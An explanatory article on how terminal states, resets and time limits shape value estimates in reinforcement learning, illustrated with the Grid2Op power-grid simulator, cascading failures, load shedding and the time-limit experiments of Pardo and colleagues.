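# Game-Over States and Episode Resets in Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Systems

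## Episodes, terminal states and resets in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Researchers use it to train controllers for robots, vehicles and electricity grids, often in simulators, where mistakes harm nobody. Suppose an agent controlling a simulated grid makes a serious mistake. A power line overloads and disconnects, others follow, and a whole region loses power. The simulator stops, then restarts almost immediately with every line back in service. The agent doesn't have to operate the grid during the outage or wait for repairs, which raises the question of what it can learn from the failure.

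Ending an episode at a blackout affects what the agent learns more than one might expect, because it cuts short the sum of rewards the agent learns from. The size of the effect depends on which rewards the sum includes.

### Rewards, returns and values

The standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes learning as a step-by-step exchange between an agent and its environment, which is everything outside the agent. At each step, the agent receives a state, which describes the situation, and chooses an action. One step later, the environment returns a new state and a single number called the reward. For a power grid, the state might list the flow on every line, the output of every power station and the demand in every town, and an action might switch off a line or raise a generator's output. The agent's policy gives the probability of choosing each possible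 action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward.

The rewards are also the only place where the designer states the goal. In the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Sutton and Barto advise designers to reward what they want achieved and to leave out their ideas about how to achieve it. A chess program that earns reward for capturing pieces may learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

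What the agent tries to maximise is the discounted return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number below 1. Each further step into the future multiplies a reward's weight by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a grid simulator that advances five minutes at a time, a reward one day, or 288 steps, away has about 6 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. With the same $\gamma$, an agent that earns a reward of 1 at every step for ever has a return of 100, because the weights add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$.

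Nobody knows the return in advance, since demand changes and lines fail at random. The agent therefore works with an average. The value of a state $s$ under a policy $\pi$ is the return to expect from that state if the agent keeps to that policy:

$$v_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\,G_t \mid S_t = s\,\right]$$

The agent cannot look this number up either. It has to estimate it from experience, and in practice "value function" usually means the estimate.

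An agent can improve the estimate by waiting until a run is over, adding up the rewards that followed each state, and averaging over many runs. Most grid agents instead update their estimates during the run, using some variant of the basic rule given in *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025). The agent takes one step, adds the reward it receives to the discounted estimate for the state it reaches, and moves its old estimate part of the way towards the result. Suppose it valued a state at 80, received a reward of 1, and landed in a state that it values at 40. The result is $1 + 0.99 \times 40 = 40.6$. If the agent moves a tenth of the way, its estimate for the first state drops from 80 to about 76. Updating one value estimate from the estimate for the next state is called bootstrapping. The effect of a disaster spreads backwards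 through the estimates in the same way, from each state to the one before it.

### What an ending means to the agent

Some tasks go on indefinitely, while others are divided into episodes, which are single runs from a starting state to an ending, like separate games of chess. In Sutton and Barto's account, every episode finishes in a terminal state, after which the agent can collect no further reward in that episode. A reset then puts the system back into a starting state, which may be the same every time or drawn at random from a fixed probability distribution called the reset distribution. When an episode ends because the system failed, grid researchers call it a game over.

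Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Gymnasium*, describe a widely used software interface between agents and simulators, and its rule on this point is strict: after a terminal state, no further step is possible until a reset. (A time limit also ends an episode, but it does so from outside, and the agent's estimates have to treat it differently.)

The next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. An agent that has just blacked out a region draws its next starting state from the same distribution as an agent that has just brought the grid safely to the end of its task. Sutton and Barto also treat all endings, good and bad, as a single terminal state, with different rewards for the different outcomes. The value of this state is always zero. The reset itself therefore does not penalize failure, and the agent can learn that a blackout is worse than a success only from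 the rewards it receives on the way to the ending or misses afterwards.

The missing rewards are easier to see if the agent enters an absorbing state instead of the episode stopping. An absorbing state leads only to itself and gives zero reward at every step. An episode with the rewards +1, +1, +1 then becomes the endless sequence +1, +1, +1, 0, 0, 0 and so on. Both sequences have the same sum, with or without discounting. Sutton and Barto use this device so that one formula for the return covers both tasks that end and tasks that do not.

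When a blackout ends the episode, the return is calculated as if the power never came back on. Suppose the agent earns 1 for every step with the power on, and $\gamma$ is again 0.99. A grid that will run forever is worth 100, while a grid that will black out after ten more rewards is worth about 9.6. The blackout therefore lowers the value by about 90, even though the simulator contains no explicit penalty. The intact grid that appears after the reset does not reduce this loss, because its rewards belong to another episode. If the sum continued across the reset, the blackout would barely lower the value, because the next state would be a healthy grid worth about 100.

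Receiving zero reward after termination is a loss, though, only if continuing would have brought a positive return. In a task where every ordinary step brings a negative reward, ending the episode early raises the return.

A failure does not have to be a terminal state. In one of Sutton and Barto's examples, a cart moves along a track and tries to keep a hinged pole upright. If the pole tips too far or the cart runs off the track, the attempt fails and the pole is reset to vertical. A designer can treat each attempt as an episode and give a reward of +1 for every step without failure. The designer can also treat all the attempts as one endless task, with a reward of −1 at each failure and zero otherwise, so that later failures count toward the same return as the first. Either way, the agent does best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. In the endless version, however, the reset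 is part of the environment, and the task continues from an upright pole after each failure.

Another of their examples, a robot that collects empty cans, also works like this. If its battery runs flat, somebody rescues it, and it receives a reward of −3 and continues with a full battery. That seems a fair description of an office robot with people around to carry it to the charger. Whether either version fairly describes a blackout depends on how grids fail and recover.

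### How a grid is run, and how it fails

A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries electricity from power stations to the local networks that supply homes and factories. The French grid has more than 6,500 nodes, 3,000 generating units and 10,000 lines (Lerousseau, 2018, *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network*). Its operators work from a control centre day and night.

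*Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (Kelly, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2020) lists three conditions that operators must maintain everywhere and at all times. Generation must match consumption, voltage must stay within about 10 per cent of its intended level, and no line or transformer may carry more than its thermal limit. Researchers have so far mainly given grid agents the job of keeping within thermal limits, and left generation balance and voltage to the simulator.

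A power line has a thermal limit because current heats it, and the heating grows with the square of the current. The metal expands and the line sags. If it sags too far, electricity can jump across the remaining air to the ground or to a person. Wind and cool weather raise the limit a little, and hot sun lowers it. Grid researchers track the danger with a loading ratio, the flow on a line divided by its limit. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), for example, makes this ratio central to the agent's problem. A short overload, with the ratio above 1, is usually tolerable, but if it persists the line is likely to disconnect.

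Power spreads over all the available paths according to their resistance, so operators cannot choose which line it takes. They can change the paths by switching lines in or out or by regrouping the connections inside a substation, and these are the cheapest remedies. Ordering some power stations to produce more and others less costs money, and cutting off customers is the last resort.

The same physics makes failures spread. Disconnecting an overloaded line protects it, but the power it carried moves to the remaining lines. One of those may then exceed its limit and disconnect too. This chain is called a cascading failure, and if it continues long enough, it causes a blackout. Kelly and colleagues trace the 2003 North American blackout to a line that sagged and discharged to the ground.

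The main defence is the n-1 rule, which requires the grid to stay within its limits after losing any single element, whether a line, a transformer or a generator. Suppose two identical lines run side by side, each carrying 60 megawatts with a limit of 100. Neither is overloaded, but the grid breaks the rule because losing either line would put 120 megawatts on the other. The operator has to reduce the flow to 50 megawatts on each line before anything fails. To check a real grid, Lerousseau explains, operators simulate it repeatedly, removing a different element each time.

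The n-1 rule protects against one loss. After that loss, the operator needs time and information to secure the grid against the next one. On 21 June 2024, a day of extreme heat in the western Balkans, the regional grid had passed its n-1 checks. At 12:09 a line in Montenegro short-circuited because vegetation had grown too close to it. Twelve minutes later the same thing happened to a line between Albania and Greece. Protection equipment then cut off three more lines because of excess current, the voltage collapsed, and Albania, Montenegro, Bosnia and Herzegovina and part of Croatia lost power. According to the final report from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, one root cause was that n-1 monitoring did not detect the overloads after the first line was lost (*Grid Incident in South-East Europe on 21 June 2024*, 2025). Deciding how to act in the twelve minutes between the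 first two losses is a sequential decision problem of the kind that reinforcement learning addresses, which is one reason grid operators are interested in it.

Blackouts can have causes other than overloaded lines. ENTSO-E (2026) concluded that Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025 because voltage rose too fast and generators disconnected one after another. An agent trained in a simulator that controls voltage automatically gets no practice in preventing this kind of blackout.

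### Why agents train in simulators

An agent that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and Kelly and colleagues rule out letting it make them on a real network. Training on a real network would also take too long. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent for about 40 million steps on a small test grid with 14 substations and 20 lines. If each step represents five minutes on the grid, that is about 380 years. Simulators can supply this much experience. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition whose entrants could download training material that often covered thousands of simulated years.

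Lerousseau considered copying human experts instead but found the records inadequate. The French operator logs everything its dispatchers do but not why, and they often act in anticipation of problems that never appear in the data. But the physics of a grid is well understood, and a program can compute the flows for any arrangement of lines.

A simulator also provides many examples of failure. On Zetto and colleagues' test grid, a controller that never acts lasts 847 steps on average, or just under three days. Real grids fail far less often. The Iberian blackout was the worst on the European system in more than 20 years, as ECO News reported in *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). An agent that learned only from the historical record would have very few examples of the failures it most needs to avoid.

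Catastrophic losses on a power grid are far larger than ordinary ones. Energy lost as heat in the lines and fees paid to power stations for changing their output are small costs that recur every day, so an agent soon has a fair idea of their average. The Balkan blackout took out 2,214 megawatts of generation within minutes. A loss on that scale affects hospitals, factories and, as Lerousseau points out, patients who depend on equipment at home. If one such event can outweigh several quiet years, a record of those years is a poor guide to the average cost of running a grid.

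Some of the damage is also permanent, or close to it. Power can return fairly quickly. In the Balkans, restoration began at 12:33 and operators had reconnected all customers by about four in the afternoon. Equipment takes longer. Lerousseau estimates that replacing a melted high-voltage line takes several weeks and may cost millions of euros. If a sagging line kills someone, that loss is permanent. The agent's training includes no recovery period. Its value estimates treat the blackout as permanent, but the next episode starts immediately with an intact grid, so the agent never has to operate a damaged one.

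## How a simulated power grid reaches game over and restarts

Researchers train many power grid agents in Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from RTE, the company that operates the French transmission grid. Its main use is running a competition series called Learning to Run a Power Network. Grid2Op passes the state of the grid to a separate program, the power flow solver, which solves the electrical equations to find how much power each line carries. Grid2Op's developers wrote the rules around that calculation, including when an overloaded line disconnects and when the episode stops. A game over therefore depends partly on physics and partly on what the developers decided to count as a failure.

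### One step of the simulator

Every episode runs on a scenario, a fixed time series of demand, generation and planned maintenance. According to Grid2Op's documentation, the series describe what each producer and consumer would do if the lines could carry unlimited power. Production and demand match at every step, and the agent must deliver the power over lines with limited capacity. A step usually represents five minutes.

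The agent begins the step by submitting an action. If the action breaks a rule of the game, for instance by changing a substation again too soon, RTE's source code replaces it with doing nothing and the episode continues. The simulator then reads the new demand and planned generation from the next row of the scenario. Since the agent chose its action based on the previous row, the action has to work under a demand for which the agent had at most a forecast.

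Next, the simulator sets the generators. An agent can ask some power stations to produce more and others less, limit the output of wind and solar farms (grid operators call this curtailment), or charge and discharge batteries. Generators cannot follow every request. In Grid2Op's *Elements modeled in this environment and their main properties*, the developers list the limits on each generator $i$ at every step $t$:

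$$\underline{g}_i \le g_{i,t} \le \overline{g}_i, \qquad -\underline{\delta}_i \le g_{i,t+1} - g_{i,t} \le \overline{\delta}_i$$

$g_{i,t}$ is the generator's output, $\underline{g}_i$ and $\overline{g}_i$ are its minimum and maximum, and $\underline{\delta}_i$ and $\overline{\delta}_i$ are the furthest it can move down or up in one step. The adjustments must also sum to zero because the scenario started in balance. If the agent curtails a wind farm by 50 megawatts, other power stations have to supply those 50 megawatts. The simulator searches for the set of outputs that satisfies all the limits and is closest to the agent's request.

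Sometimes no such set exists. For example, the other stations might be able to add only 30 megawatts in five minutes. The episode then ends in the terminal state, although nobody has lost power and the solver has not run. According to the error message in RTE's code, "a generator would be damaged in real life". An optional setting avoids many of these endings by reducing the curtailment or the battery power to an amount the generators can absorb.

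If the generators can comply, the simulator calls the solver. By this point the simulator has determined which lines are in service, how each substation groups its connections, and how much power each generator produces and each consumer uses. Planned maintenance or a simulated opponent that attacks the grid can also take lines out at this point. The solver tries to find voltages and flows that satisfy the equations for electric circuits. For alternating current these equations are nonlinear, as Lerousseau explains, and programs solve them with methods such as Newton's, which start from a guess and improve it step by step. If the guesses don't settle on an answer, the solver has diverged, and the episode ends.

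Divergence often means that no physically possible state would meet the demand over the lines in service, but it is still only a failed calculation and doesn't show who would have lost power. In a related ending, the episode stops because the agent chooses an arrangement of connections that the solver cannot apply. This is more clearly an artefact of the software, and a developer's comment in the code proposes cancelling the action and continuing instead.

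Grid2Op also ends the game if a load (such as a town or a factory) or a generator loses its connection to the grid, or if the grid splits into separate parts. After a split, production would have to match consumption within each part, and the developers assume that it most likely would not. Real grids sometimes keep running for a while as separate islands, so this rule is stricter than the physics requires.

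If the solver finds a solution, the simulator compares the flow on every line with the line's thermal limit and emulates two kinds of protection equipment. One disconnects a line at once when its flow exceeds a set multiple of the limit, which Grid2Op calls a hard overflow. The other disconnects a line with a milder overload only if the overload lasts too long. In an older version of Grid2Op's documentation, the default is two steps above the limit, and a line that the protection disconnects stays out of service for ten steps, or fifty minutes.

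Whenever the protection removes a line, the simulator reruns the solver without it, checks the new flows, and removes further lines if necessary. This is how Grid2Op produces a cascading failure. The loop must end because the grid has a finite number of lines, so a test grid with 20 lines allows at most 20 repetitions. The result is either a surviving grid with fewer lines or a game over. All the repetitions happen within a single step, so a cascade of severe overloads can start and finish between two of the agent's actions. If the grid survives, the simulator reads off the flows and voltages, updates its record of how long each line has been overloaded, and gives the agent a new observation.

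Grid2Op's documentation represents all these endings with a single absorbing state. An episode that reaches the last row of its scenario also ends in that state.

### What the agent receives at the end

After each step, the simulator returns an observation, a reward, a flag called "done" and diagnostic data called "info". A game over sets "done" to true, and the simulator returns no further observations until it is reset.

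The observation that comes with the flag is no use either. RTE warns in its notes that the code has not updated it properly and that nobody should use it. The code fills it with placeholder values so that a plot of the grid shows everything shut down. An agent therefore sees the overloaded grid before the collapse, but not which towns still have power or which lines are still usable afterward.

The reward, which the designer chooses, is the only signal of how bad the ending was. The "done" flag is true whenever the calculation has failed, the generator settings are infeasible, or the scenario has run out of data, so it doesn't show which of these ended the episode. To distinguish a blackout from a completed scenario, a program has to check the diagnostic data, which include a list of errors that is empty if nothing went wrong.

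The diagnostic data also record the cascade in some detail. Each line has a number for the round in which overloads disconnected it: 0 for the first round, 1 for the next, and so on, with −1 for lines that stayed in service. RTE describes the diagnostic data as helpful for debugging and sometimes for learning, but most reinforcement learning algorithms ignore them and update their estimates from only the observation, the reward and the flag.

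### A collapse on four substations

Before Grid2Op, Lerousseau built a simpler simulator for the same purpose, and the 2018 report on it includes an example of a game over on a grid small enough to check by hand. The grid has four substations, with power stations at substations 1 and 4 and customers at substations 2 and 3. The text mentions four lines, but the reward calculation adds up five flows, and the power balances at every substation only if there are five lines. Each line has a limit of 100 megawatts.

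At the first time step, the power stations at substations 1 and 4 produce 150 and 50 megawatts, and the customers at substations 2 and 3 consume 50 and 150. Substation 1 sends 82.86 megawatts to substation 2 and 67.14 to substation 4. Substation 4 adds its own 50 and sends 45.13 to substation 2 and 72.01 to substation 3. Substation 2 supplies 50 to its customers and sends the remaining 77.99 to substation 3. Every line is below its limit.

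Demand at substation 2 then rises from 50 to 100 megawatts, and the power station at substation 1 raises its output from 150 to 200 megawatts to cover it. Only two lines leave substation 1, and each can carry at most 100 megawatts. The line to substation 2 takes more than half of the power and becomes overloaded.

Lerousseau's example agent never acts, so the simulator disconnects the overloaded line and recalculates. All 200 megawatts from substation 1 now have to go through the line to substation 4, which is twice that line's limit. Two other lines, with a combined limit of 200 megawatts, have to carry 250 megawatts from substation 4 to the customers. All three lines are overloaded, so the simulator disconnects them too. The only line left, between substations 2 and 3, connects two groups of customers but no power station, so the whole grid is out after one overload and one step without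 a response.

The agent could have prevented this by splitting substation 2 into two separate groups of connections. One group joins the customers there to the line from substation 1, and the other joins the line from substation 4 to the line towards substation 3. The customers at substation 2 then take their 100 megawatts from substation 1 alone. The other 100 from the power station at substation 1 goes to substation 4, and substation 3 gets its 150 from substation 4 by two routes. No customer loses power, and no power station has to change its output.

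This remedy leaves no margin, because both lines out of substation 1 now carry exactly 100 megawatts, their limit. Lerousseau counts the grid as free of overloads, although a line at exactly its limit is overloaded under the report's own formal definition. The repaired grid also breaks the n-1 rule, because losing either line would cause an immediate failure. Lerousseau left this rule out of the simulator because checking it would take too much computation. An agent in such a simulator loses the game when the grid collapses, and this game-over condition does not itself teach the agent to keep the reserve that human operators insist on.

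The outcome of the example also depends on how quickly the lines disconnect. In Lerousseau's version, every overloaded line disconnects immediately, so the agent has a single action between seeing the overload and losing the grid. Under Grid2Op's milder rule, a line disconnects immediately only if its flow is more than twice its limit. No flow in the example is above 200 megawatts, so the collapse would take several steps, and the agent could act at each of them. It would still need to act before the first line disconnects, because after that the power station at substation 1 has 200 megawatts to deliver through one line that can carry 100, and regrouping connections cannot solve that.

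The 2018 design and Grid2Op also differ in when new demand arrives. In the 2018 design, the simulator tests the agent's action against the demand that the agent has just observed, and only then loads the next values. The agent in the example can observe the overload and has everything it needs to remove it. In Grid2Op, the new demand arrives before the action takes effect, so the rise from 50 to 100 megawatts could cause a severe overload, and even a game over, before the agent had observed any problem. Agents in Grid2Op have to prepare for changes in demand as well as react to them. This is closer to how operators work, but it makes it harder to tell from the last observation what went wrong.

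### Two ways to restart

After a blackout, Lerousseau's simulator restored the original structure of the grid and continued with the remaining time steps. In another passage of the report, the player has to load the next run, so the design may not have been fully settled. The simulator was later available as pypownet, whose documentation describes the game-over options as customisable. Grid2Op by default drops the rest of the scenario and moves to another time series at each reset.

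Under Lerousseau's rule, a reset reconnects the disconnected lines and restores the original arrangement of the substations, but the clock advances by only one step. If demand in the four-substation example were still 250 megawatts, the line to substation 2 would immediately overload again. If the agent still did nothing, the grid would keep blacking out until demand fell.

This has some advantages for training. The agent can retry the hard situation immediately, and if it tries splitting substation 2, it can learn that this works. It also experiences every scenario in full, including the hours after a failure. But the physics is unrealistic, because power returns to the whole grid within one step, at full demand.

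When Grid2Op restarts after a game over, it clears the damage and also changes the demand, the weather behind the wind and solar output, and the maintenance schedule. If a cold evening with one line under maintenance caused the blackout, the next episode may well start on a mild night with every line in service. The agent can return to that evening only when the same scenario is repeated and it survives long enough to reach it. The agent doesn't play the hours after the failure, so if it tends to fail early, it gets little practice with the later parts of a scenario.

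When the environment restarts, RTE's code also resets to zero the counters that show how long each line has been overloaded, and it ends the waiting periods during which the agent may not act on a line or substation. A line that was two steps from disconnection before the game over therefore restarts with no overload history.

By default, each reset gives the agent a new scenario and an orderly grid. Users can change the reset distribution by choosing the time series, setting the grid's initial state, or starting partway through a scenario. They could use these options to imitate Lerousseau's rule or to train the agent repeatedly on one difficult evening.

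The Grid2Op change log (2026) lists a bug, fixed in version 1.11, that allowed a cascading failure to start at the first observation after a reset. An earlier bug could disconnect lines even before the first step, because the program applied its thermal limits too soon. Some agents may therefore have lost episodes, or started them with lines missing, for reasons unrelated to their actions. How often this happened is unclear, but it probably made little difference to an agent trained over millions of steps.

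### What a single ending leaves out

The four-substation collapse cut off all 250 megawatts of demand. Grid2Op would also stop if a single small town lost its connection while the rest of the grid kept working. Its standard 14-substation test grid has 11 loads, and losing one leads to the same terminal state as losing all of them.

An engineer would compare these outages by the energy that customers did not receive:

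$$E = \sum_t \sum_i \left(d_{i,t} - s_{i,t}\right)\Delta t$$

In this formula, $d_{i,t}$ is the power that load $i$ needs at step $t$, $s_{i,t}$ is the power it gets, and $\Delta t$ is the length of the step in hours. A town that needs 10 megawatts and loses power for one hour goes without 10 megawatt-hours. If the whole four-substation grid had no power for three and a half hours, the loss would be 875 megawatt-hours, but the "done" flag would be the same as for the town's outage.

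A designer cannot easily correct this afterwards by making the reward depend on $E$, because the simulator has no values for the formula. When the solver diverges, it produces no flows and the simulator skips the rest of the step, so it does not calculate how much of the demand the grid could still supply. The number of lines in the cascade record partly indicates the extent of the damage, but a long cascade in a remote area can affect fewer people than the loss of one line to a city.

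Grid2Op does not capture how long a blackout lasts because it does not simulate restoration. Restoring power after the 2024 Balkan blackout would take roughly 40 steps at Grid2Op's usual pace, and an agent would have to decide which lines to energise first and in what order to bring back power stations and towns. Without those steps, an agent cannot learn that some failures take far longer to repair than others.

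The developers had reasons for ending the episode where they did. Grid2Op's documentation describes a transmission operator's main objective as meeting demand at all times, so any lost load is a failure. Lerousseau wanted to avoid cutting off customers "at all cost". The usual solvers also calculate only steady states. They can find the flows on a working grid, but they cannot model the seconds of a collapse or the hours of a restoration, so results from a simulation that continued through a collapse would have little connection to reality. The simple ending is adequate as long as agents compete only on keeping the whole grid running.

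The game-over rule causes trouble when the best available decision is to cut off some customers on purpose, which grid operators call load shedding. In the four-substation example, if the agent could not split substation 2, it could cut demand there by 50 megawatts and lower the output at substation 1 by the same amount. This would bring every flow back to its value at the first time step, and customers would still receive 200 of the 250 megawatts they wanted. Under the game-over rule, though, the agent would lose just as completely as if it had let the whole grid go dark.

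Suppose that every game over is worth 0 to a trained agent and that a surviving grid is worth a positive amount $V$. If the agent sheds load, it gets 0 for certain. If it does nothing and the grid has a probability $p$ of surviving, it expects $pV$, which is greater than 0 for any $p$ above 0. The agent will therefore accept a 99 per cent chance of a total blackout to avoid the certainty of cutting power to one town. Any operator would shed the load instead. More training would not change the agent's choice, because it is correct under these rules.

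### Continuing after a disconnection

In July 2024, a contributor to the project listed the default game-over conditions in *Allow loads / generators to be disconnected without a game over* (DEUCE1957, 2024) and asked the developers to relax the one for lost loads and generators so that researchers could study load shedding. The contributor worked around the condition by editing the scenario files in advance to set the demand or generation to zero. Researchers can use this method to test a grid without a given load, but they fix the time of its removal beforehand, so the agent has no decision to make about it.

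According to Grid2Op's *Releases*, the developers added this option, which they call detachment, in version 1.11, released in April 2025. It allows an episode to continue after the agent disconnects a load or a generator. It also gives the agent new actions for doing so and new entries in the observation that show what it has disconnected. The option is off unless the user sets "allow_detachment=True" when creating the environment, so the old rule still applies under the standard settings. All results published before 2025 were obtained under that rule.

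Detachment removes one cause of game over, but others remain, such as the solver failing to find a solution. The agent can now disconnect a town and keep operating the rest of the grid within its limits. It sees the consequences in the following steps, which was impossible when the disconnection ended the episode. The size of a deliberate outage is also visible, because the simulator keeps calculating flows and the observation shows which loads are off. If the agent later reconnects those loads, the outage also has a duration, and a designer can calculate $E$ for it.

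The same version of Grid2Op also lets users adjust other game-over conditions. They can switch off the routine that rearranges generator outputs, leaving that job to the agent, and choose whether an episode stops when a generator breaks one of its limits. Episodes can therefore end on different events in two studies that use the same grid and scenarios, so readers need to know these settings to compare survival times.

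Disconnecting customers makes a grid easier to run because there is less power to move. Under the old rule, the game over kept agents from doing this. When agents are allowed to detach loads, only the reward can discourage it, so a designer who forgets to penalize lost demand may end up with an agent that disconnects a town whenever a line is heavily loaded.

The detachment option took some time to mature. Grid2Op's package page now lists a tutorial on it, and later releases included repairs. Version 1.12.1, for example, fixed the counters that track how long a generator has been on or off after a detachment. The slowdown in simulation may have mattered more to researchers. In the developers' own test on a 118-substation grid, the last version before detachment ran 1,170 steps per second, and version 1.11 ran 250. The release notes give no cause for the slowdown, and version 1.12.1 restored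 the speed to 1,220. An agent that needs 40 million steps would take about nine and a half hours to simulate at 1,170 steps per second and almost two days at 250.

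## How the end of an episode changes the agent's value estimates

When an episode ends, the learning algorithm's final update needs both the reward for the last step and a value for what comes afterwards. Grid2Op's "done" flag doesn't supply that value, so most algorithms use either zero or the agent's own estimate for the state in which the episode stopped. The two differ greatly when the grid is healthy, and using zero then can teach the agent that finishing a scenario safely is as bad as a blackout.

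### The update at the last step

An agent that bootstraps moves its old estimate for a state part of the way towards a target. In the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the formula for this target includes a factor for endings:

$$y = r + \gamma\,(1-d)\,V(s')$$

Here $y$ is the target, $r$ is the reward, $V(s')$ is the estimate for the next state, and $d$ is 1 if the next state is terminal and 0 otherwise. Programmers call $(1-d)$ a mask because it removes the next state's estimate from the target when $d$ is 1.

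Suppose an episode ends with a reward of 1, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the agent values the next state at 100, as it would if it expected the grid to run forever. For the same reward and state, the target depends on whether the ending counts as a termination or a truncation. A termination is part of the task and no reward can follow it, so $d = 1$ and the target is 1. In a truncation, something outside the task, such as a time limit, cuts the episode short, so $d = 0$ and the target is $1 + 0.99 \times 100 = 100$.

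A program that leaves out the mask makes the opposite mistake and includes future value in the target for a blackout. Many simulators reset automatically, so the next state in memory may be the healthy grid that opens the next episode, and the agent then learns that blackouts are harmless. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that such bugs often worsen learning without crashing the program. It suggests an automatic check that the target equals the immediate reward at every terminal step. This check catches a missing mask but not a wrong label, such as a time limit marked as terminal.

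### How a failure lowers the values before it

The update at the last step changes the estimate for only one state. Suppose a power grid passes through states A, B and C and then blacks out, whatever the agent does. The agent initially values all three states at 100 and moves an estimate a tenth of the way to its target with each update.

On the first run, A and B keep their values, because each leads to a state that still looks healthy. C has a target of 1 and drops to 90.1. On the second run, B's target is $1 + 0.99 \times 90.1 = 90.2$, so B drops to about 99, while C drops further, to about 81. A starts to fall only on the third run. After many runs the estimates settle at 1 for C, 1.99 for B and 2.97 for A. In general, a state from which the agent will collect $n$ more rewards before the blackout is worth

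$$V_n = 1 + \gamma + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} = 100\,(1 - 0.99^n).$$

Ten steps before the blackout, this is 9.6, as in the earlier example. It is 63 a hundred steps before and 94.5 a full day (288 steps) before. An agent with this discount factor therefore values a grid that will fail in a day almost as highly as one that will never fail. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the same blackout a day ahead would reduce the value by three quarters. The discount factor determines how far ahead of a blackout the value estimate drops noticeably, and no change to $d$ can make up for a low discount factor.

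Collisions work the same way in driving. *ReBound* (2026), which trains agents for fast driving, points out that the usual target makes the agent estimate its return only up to the first collision. Its own method instead treats the reset as a continuation with a penalty.

Many algorithms speed up the spread by combining the errors of many steps in one update. *rl-triton* (Zehnder, 2026) gives the formulas for several of them. In the most common, generalized advantage estimation, an error $k$ steps ahead has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^k$, where $\lambda$ is a setting between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.95$, a shortfall of 99 at the blackout lowers the target for the state twenty steps earlier by about 29 within a single run, and the error from a mislabelled ending spreads just as fast.

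### When a time limit looks like a failure

In the Gymnasium interface, as Towers and colleagues describe it, an episode terminates when the system reaches a particular state and is truncated when it reaches a time limit. Researchers set time limits mainly to give the agent more varied experience, since a reset takes it to a new starting state.

If the program sets $d$ to 1 at the time limit, a healthy grid has a target of 1 whenever time happens to run out there and a target near 100 on every other visit. An agent that cannot see the clock has no way to tell these visits apart, so its estimate settles somewhere in between. If the limit falls on any given step with probability $p$, the estimate for a grid that never fails becomes

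$$V = \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-p)}.$$

This gives 50 instead of 100 for episodes of about 100 steps, 91 for 1,000 steps, and about 99 for a four-week grid scenario of 8,064 steps. The loss is therefore small for long scenarios at this discount factor, but at $\gamma = 0.999$ the four-week scenario would still lose about a tenth of its value.

The error also grows as the agent improves, because a poor agent usually fails long before the time limit, while a good one reaches it in nearly every episode. Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) saw this in simulated walking robots in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*. The standard learner often kept pace at first, then levelled off once it was good enough to reach the time limit in many episodes.

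Their paper sets out the two usual remedies. Which of them applies depends on whether the deadline belongs to the task.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should see how much time is left, which Pardo and colleagues call time-awareness. By their account, Harada first showed in 1997 that this matters for reinforcement learning, but later researchers largely overlooked it. The value then depends on both the state and the number of steps left, and a value of zero after the last step is correct. Their simplest example has a safe state and a trap. Jumping into the trap gives a reward of 1, and every step spent there gives a reward of −1. An agent that sees the remaining time can wait and jump at the last moment, while the best policy for an agent that can't see it is never to jump.

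If the deadline exists only to make training convenient, the program should set $d$ to 0 there and use the estimate for the last state. This method, called partial-episode bootstrapping, is valid for any ending that the task did not cause, provided the agent's estimates are reliable enough to replace the rewards that would have followed.

### What the two remedies do in experiments

Pardo and colleagues compared both remedies with the standard method on a small grid. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching one corner and 20 for reaching the opposite corner. Each move gives a reward of -1, staying put gives 0, and the episode stops after three steps.

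The standard agent always headed for the nearest goal, even when it could not get there in time. This behavior follows from its value estimates. The square next to the better goal is worth 49. One square further out, the correct value without a time limit would be $0.99 \times 49 - 1 = 47.5$, but the standard agent runs out of time on a third of its training moves from there and counts the future reward as zero when it does. By the paper's formula, its estimate is about 31 for that square and about 20 for the next one out. These estimates are too low if time is unlimited and too high if the agent has only one step left and cannot reach any goal. The time-aware agent went to the nearest goal when it had enough steps and otherwise stayed put. The agent with partial-episode bootstrapping always went for the goal worth 50.

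The difference matters more for safety in the experiments with Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that is rewarded for moving forward. The time-aware agent learned to throw itself forward just before the deadline and fall. This is the best policy if rewards after the deadline don't count, but it is a bad one for a robot that has to keep going. With partial-episode bootstrapping, an agent trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

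In another task, the agent pushed a cube to one target after another. This task has no failure state, so every episode ended by truncation. Pardo and colleagues trained agents on 50-step episodes and tested them on 1,000-step episodes. The agent that bootstrapped at the time limit reached far more targets than the standard agent.

Time limits also affect experience replay, in which the agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. How often the limit ends an episode in a given state depends on how the agent was behaving when it stored the step, so old records become misleading as its behavior changes. In a maze-like task with a 200-step limit, the standard learner got rapidly worse as its memory grew. When the learner bootstrapped at the limit, memory size made almost no difference.

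In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) repeated the walking experiments with a different learning algorithm, running each one ten times. Bootstrapping at the time limit helped again, most clearly for the two robots that reached the limit most easily. One of them, HalfCheetah, has no failure condition.

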